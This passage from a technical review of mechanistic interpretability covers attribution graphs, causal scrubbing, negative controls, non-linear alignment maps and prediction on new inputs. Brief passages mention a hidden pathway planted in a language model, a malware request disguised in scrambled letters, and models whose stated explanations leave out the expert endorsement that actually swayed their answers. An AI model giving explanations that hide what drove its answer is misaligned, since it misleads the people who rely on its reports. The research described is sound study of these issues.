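Many of the results agreed with the graphs. In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the first path and left the others mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to itself.

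In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of ablating the first. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over subsequent layers, especially in size. They suspect that the fixed normalisation scales are partly responsible. Separate transcoders for each layer gave broadly similar results.

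The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of effects than for long ones. Even for short chains, the checks are weaker than they may seem. With attention held fixed, intervening on a feature is almost certain to produce the direct effects shown in the graph, so only the indirect effects test it. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where this had the largest effect. They also often had to reverse a feature's activation or increase it to several times its original value, which may put the model in an unnatural state.

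Such a test can also confirm a graph that skips a step. In the XOR network, suppressing the lookup feature lowers e, g and i together. The answer disappears, as the graph predicts, but it would also disappear if the network computed i from e and g, as it actually does. To distinguish these two explanations, a researcher has to change e alone in the original network and check whether i changes.

Scores based on the error terms cannot detect a substitute layer that computes the same output differently. The replacement score is the share of the influence from input to output that passes only through features and not through error terms. Zhuo and colleagues raised it from 0.577 to 0.617 by letting the transcoder distribute its active features over the layers. That leaves less of the computation unexplained, but the XOR lookup table has no reconstruction errors and would get a perfect score. It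 would also pass a test that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, which compares three ways of running transcoders: replacing one layer at a time, replacing all layers but giving each one its inputs from the original model, and replacing all layers and letting errors carry forward. Any substitute that makes no errors on the tested inputs gives similar results in all three, just as a perfect copy of each layer does.

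Fixing the attention patterns leaves out another part of the mechanism. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because attention heads find the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction but not why the model attended to it. Error terms can also hide most of a computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause.

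### Changing the substitute, or doing without it

Researchers have proposed several ways to make these explanations more faithful, and each deals with a different risk:

| Change | Risk it reduces | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian matching | Memorising inputs that the model treats normally | Worked in Olah's toy model |
| A separate transcoder for each layer | Skipping steps between layers | Preserved both steps in the XOR network, but does not prevent memorising |
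| A separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to | The discount for writing to many layers | In one informal trial on Qwen 3, the distribution of features over the layers hardly changed |
| Letting features write only to the next few layers | Long skips | Lange and colleagues proposed it without testing it |
| Starting the training from the model's own neurons | Features that depend on random starting values | Raised the share of features resembling a neuron from 11% to 92% in one layer of Gemma 3 4B |

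The figures in the last row, from Shabalin and Piotrowski, need careful interpretation because many features barely move from their starting values during training. A feature that starts as a copy of a neuron may remain one even if that is not the best description of the layer.

A more radical solution is to use the neurons themselves. A neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so there is no trained substitute that could memorise data or skip a layer. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake and that researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second model to approximate it. Earlier in 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had reported that explanations based on neurons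 can be as sparse as those based on autoencoders.

Several studies from November 2026 support this view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output, not only what activates them. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised MLP blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

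That result comes from a single model, and the number of neurons to explain may grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. The share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

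Leaving out the weak neurons is also an ablation and can cause the same problems. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the model's predictions became much worse until they trained a linear map to correct each layer's output. The corrected neurons reproduced the original predictions better than transcoders did, but the map, like a transcoder, is a trained part that the original model does not contain. A single linear map has much less capacity to introduce a mechanism that the model lacks than a transcoder with hundreds of thousands of features, but researchers should still test the explanation in the uncorrected model.

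## Tests that can show an explanation to be wrong

A wrong explanation can still score well as a circuit, pass a patching test or look plausible as an attribution graph. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that the field relied too much on intuition and urged researchers to turn it into clear hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

### Swapping whatever the explanation treats as interchangeable

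An explanation that says what an activation represents also implies which of its values you could swap without hurting the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once and measures how much worse the model performs. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced the method in their 2022 report *Causal Scrubbing*.

In their example, a model reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is. The third number and a further activation, C, are supposedly irrelevant. The test then runs as follows:

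1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which D should mean "true".
2. Choose another input for which D should also mean "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. Rebuild D from separate inputs for A and B. A's input must agree with (8, 0, 4) that the first number is above 3, so (4, 1, 9) will do. B's must agree that the second number is not, so (2, 3, 5) will do.
4. Take everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant from random inputs. This includes C, and the second and third numbers wherever they feed into A.
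5. Run the rest of the model on this mixture, and repeat for many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should hardly change. The score is

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_random is the model's loss when the labels are shuffled. If this is 1.2, the normal loss is 0.2 and the loss after scrubbing is 0.5, the hypothesis recovers 70%.

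Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The hypothesis was that two heads check the number of parentheses and the first symbol, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88% with added details of how the first two heads work, 84% with details of the third instead, and 72% with both. The score was lowest with both because a more specific hypothesis permits more exchanges, in this case from up to 51 inputs at a time. A vague explanation can therefore outscore a precise one, so comparing scores makes sense only for explanations with a similar level of detail.

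The usual account of induction heads did worse, recovering only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model on text where induction is likely to help. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let information take several more routes, for example by allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

### What causal scrubbing misses, and whether it is too strict

Some wrong hypotheses pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them an activation represents, since both permit the same exchanges. A hypothesis that leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers, can also score too well, because scrubbing replaces their output with irrelevant values.

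Another problem is that scrubbing can reduce noise. Suppose two components add errors that are always equal, each with a variance of 1. The variance of their sum is 4. If the test takes the two errors from different inputs, they become independent and the variance drops to 2, so a hypothesis that ignores the connection between the errors may appear more accurate than one that includes it. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add to the hypothesis whichever details would change the result most.

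Others find the test too demanding. One early reader worried that it set the bar too high for calling something a circuit. The test allows one activation to replace another only if the hypothesis gives them exactly the same value, so if a component encodes a continuous quantity, an activation for 0.50 can't be replaced with one for 0.51. Mixing activations from dozens of inputs may also create unnatural states, which may cause some of the lost performance. But another researcher reported that the accepted explanation of how a tiny model does modular arithmetic held up quite well under the test.

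A middling score is harder to interpret. A few months after publication, one of the method's authors admitted that they no longer knew whether an explanation scoring 50% was mostly right or practically useless. The author proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. A low score still suggests that the model depends on something the explanation omits, but it doesn't show how much the omission matters.

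### Models whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check a method directly by testing it on a model whose mechanism they already know. Tracr makes such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained so that particular components carry out the steps of a known program. This training gives them weights more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are.

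Compiled models have exposed errors in scoring as well as in searching. Three search algorithms seemed to miss part of a compiled circuit until Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation that the algorithms used. Compiled circuits also passed all of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests, so when natural circuits fail those tests, it isn't because the tests are impossible to pass.

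Geng and colleagues, whose tasks include InterpBench models, point out that when faithfulness scores misrank circuits from the same search, the search has already found a better circuit but the scores count against it.

A method that fails on a known mechanism needs correcting, but one that succeeds may not work as well on trained models. Most compiled models have no interactions between components, so they cannot test whether a method can handle backup circuits. InterpBench models are more realistic, but their training enforces the intended mechanism by swapping activations between inputs. This may make the mechanism unusually easy to recover with methods that also swap activations. Liu and Chen avoided some of this artificiality by planting a hidden pathway in an ordinary language model, but only that part of the model's mechanism is known.

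### Negative controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so some brain regions seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking analyses of neural networks in the same way, by running the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism.

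| Control | What a sound method should find |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | Nothing, or a much weaker effect than in the trained network |
| A task the model does not perform | No mechanism, or a clearly larger or less accurate circuit than for a real task |
| Other components, matched for number and strength | Clearly less damage when the researcher removes them |
| The same procedure with scrambled labels | Clearly less effect than with the true labels |

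Random weights still pass on information about which words are in a text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple classifier could use this model's activations to partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

Chance is therefore often the wrong baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested its feature-finding method on trained and untrained versions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained ones, where guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, the method found none of 175 features in two of the untrained models and 11 in the third. The method passes the control, but by a smaller margin than it beats chance.

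A comparison with a fully random network is easy to pass, because that network lacks everything the model learned. Randomising a single block or using a partly trained version makes the comparison more specific. Tests on meaningless tasks are harder to pass because they leave the trained model intact. Pruning failed such a test when it found a working circuit for an invented link between gender and the words "is" and "when".

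Matched components can also be a strong or a weak control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared its circuits with random edge sets, most of which would probably do little. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the 20 edges its search had ranked highest with two stronger controls from ranks 21 to 200: the most damaging block of 20 neighbouring edges and the most damaging of 100 random sets. Neither did as much damage as the top 20 in any of the models.

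Scrambling the labels can reveal an error that a random comparison misses. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model draws on the actual cause of its answer when explaining that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert.

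In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the endorsed option with an R² of 0.95. Changing the activations along this direction affected the explanation's next-token probabilities more than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so at most 24% to 39% could depend on which option the expert had endorsed.

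Failing this control doesn't prove that the model ignores the expert when it explains itself. The information could take another route, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment hasn't shown that the model uses it. Passing isn't conclusive either, since a fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control directions had changed its activations by different amounts.

### Several explanations of the same network

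A method can pass every control and still support several explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the tiny XOR network, each with about 536 interpretations, which gives some 45,500 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its variables when values are swapped between inputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in total.

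When each of the two hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers left out the larger circuits. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm.

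Nobody can count the explanations of a language model in this way, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that a standard search found substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer was changed. This is weaker evidence than a full count, because the differences may partly reflect a poor search.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why more than one explanation can seem to fit. The data may be too limited to choose between explanations, in which case it helps to narrow the range of permitted ones. Or the network may really have several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, which only further interventions will reveal. Two circuits that seem to compete may then both belong in the full explanation.

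Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation. They also mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

Accepting several explanations is reasonable where they agree to that extent, but competing circuits often don't. If one circuit places a step in a certain neuron and another leaves that neuron out, they may imply different results when a researcher changes that neuron in the full network. If so, an experiment could distinguish between them, even if both reproduce the original behaviour.

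### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
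- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Some activation at each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered neurons for the algorithm's steps.

A sufficiently flexible map can decode the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The match between the network's answers and the algorithm's then reflects a computation in the map.

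In their experiments, the method also succeeded on networks that couldn't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On the IOI task, they tested an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. When the map was a neural network, patched Pythia models with random weights gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. The method also matched the algorithm to Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task.

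One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match roughly followed the model's own ability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although some small recurrent networks do. Testing on new inputs also helps. The flexible map no longer worked when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

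Limiting the map to linear functions is still not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave distributed alignment search a meaningless task in Pythia-1B. The task was to make the singular verb "is" follow male subjects, such as "The man next to the counter", and the plural "are" follow female ones. They used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two dimensions, which is slightly more flexible than the usual rotation. The search found a patch with a strong effect in the intended direction.

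A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let the first number in an activation represent gender and the second the number of the verb, with a positive value giving "are". "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), so both correctly give "is". The map is

z₁ = first number, z₂ = second number − first number

For "the man", z is (−1, 0). Replacing z₁ with the woman's value gives (1, 0), which converts back to the activation (1, 1) and the verb "are". The map has connected two numbers that the model uses separately. Patching along any single direction, as a rotation allows, could raise the activation's second number to at most 0, which is not enough to change the verb.

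The model normally uses the direction that changes the verb, unlike the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, so the patched state may look fairly natural. In the successful patches, the direction separating men from women was at right angles to the one that changed the verb. For real subject-verb agreement, each prompt already lay in the region that gives its own answer.

A plausible hypothesis can have the same problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, a patch seemed to control whether the model carries a one when adding two-digit numbers. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. The researchers acknowledge that other components might have compensated. More tellingly, they could use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no account of carrying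 would explain.

These results don't rule out linear maps, but a high success rate isn't enough to accept one. A researcher should also test whether the same kind of map can fit a meaningless variant of the task, and whether the model needs the directions the map uses.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

If many explanations fit the original data, a natural test is whether they predict the model's behaviour on other data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could get every training string right by checking either that there were as many closing as opening parentheses or that they nested properly. New strings such as ")(" showed which rule each model had learned.

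Li and colleagues found that some attention heads distinguished the positions at which more parentheses had closed than opened. Models in which a head did this on the familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new ones.

They then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes the pattern. In models whose heads consistently attended to the violations, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected. But in models with a more common type of head, which attended to violations only when the string also ended on one, the nesting rule became stronger, so the pattern had been working against the rule it predicted. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted the rule, but removing the pattern had almost no effect.

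The same ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unnecessary in the original test may therefore matter a lot on new inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms work on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

They argue that prediction is a worthwhile goal in itself, and don't claim that their interpretation is mechanistically faithful. Prediction may be enough for someone who only wants to know which models will fail on new data, but not for someone who wants to change a model. Removing the more common type of head to weaken the nesting rule, for example, would have strengthened it. The method also learned its signs from hundreds of comparable models, and nobody has that many comparable large language models.

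Testing a mechanistic explanation on new inputs is better for refuting it than for confirming it. If the explanation makes a definite prediction about an unfamiliar input and the model does something else, the explanation is wrong or doesn't apply to that input. A correct prediction may come from a feature that only occurs alongside the real mechanism. The explanation must therefore also predict the effects of interventions.

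### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

All these tests depend on assumptions, such as that a patch activates no hidden pathway. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers that describe their findings in causal terms state such assumptions. They selected ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what would make that support valid, and three more did so in part.

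In a further sample of 30 papers, two people judged that between 19 and 26 had made this substitution, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. None had a section on assumptions, but this means little because the two people saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and had one person assess them, so we can't tell from either sample how common the problem is in the field.

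Their assessment can be harsh. For example, they record no test in *Interpretability in the Wild* that could have refuted its claims, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, and reported the failures they found. Wang and colleagues do not say how those failures should change the reader's view of the circuit.

Lin and Liu propose that papers include a section that says whether they make a causal claim, names the method that supports it, lists the method's assumptions, tests at least one, and explains what follows if an assumption is false. They concede that such a section could become a formality. The requirement to test an assumption is the hardest to satisfy with boilerplate. For a patching experiment, the test could mean repeating the patch while holding later neurons within their natural ranges and reporting how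 much of the effect remains.
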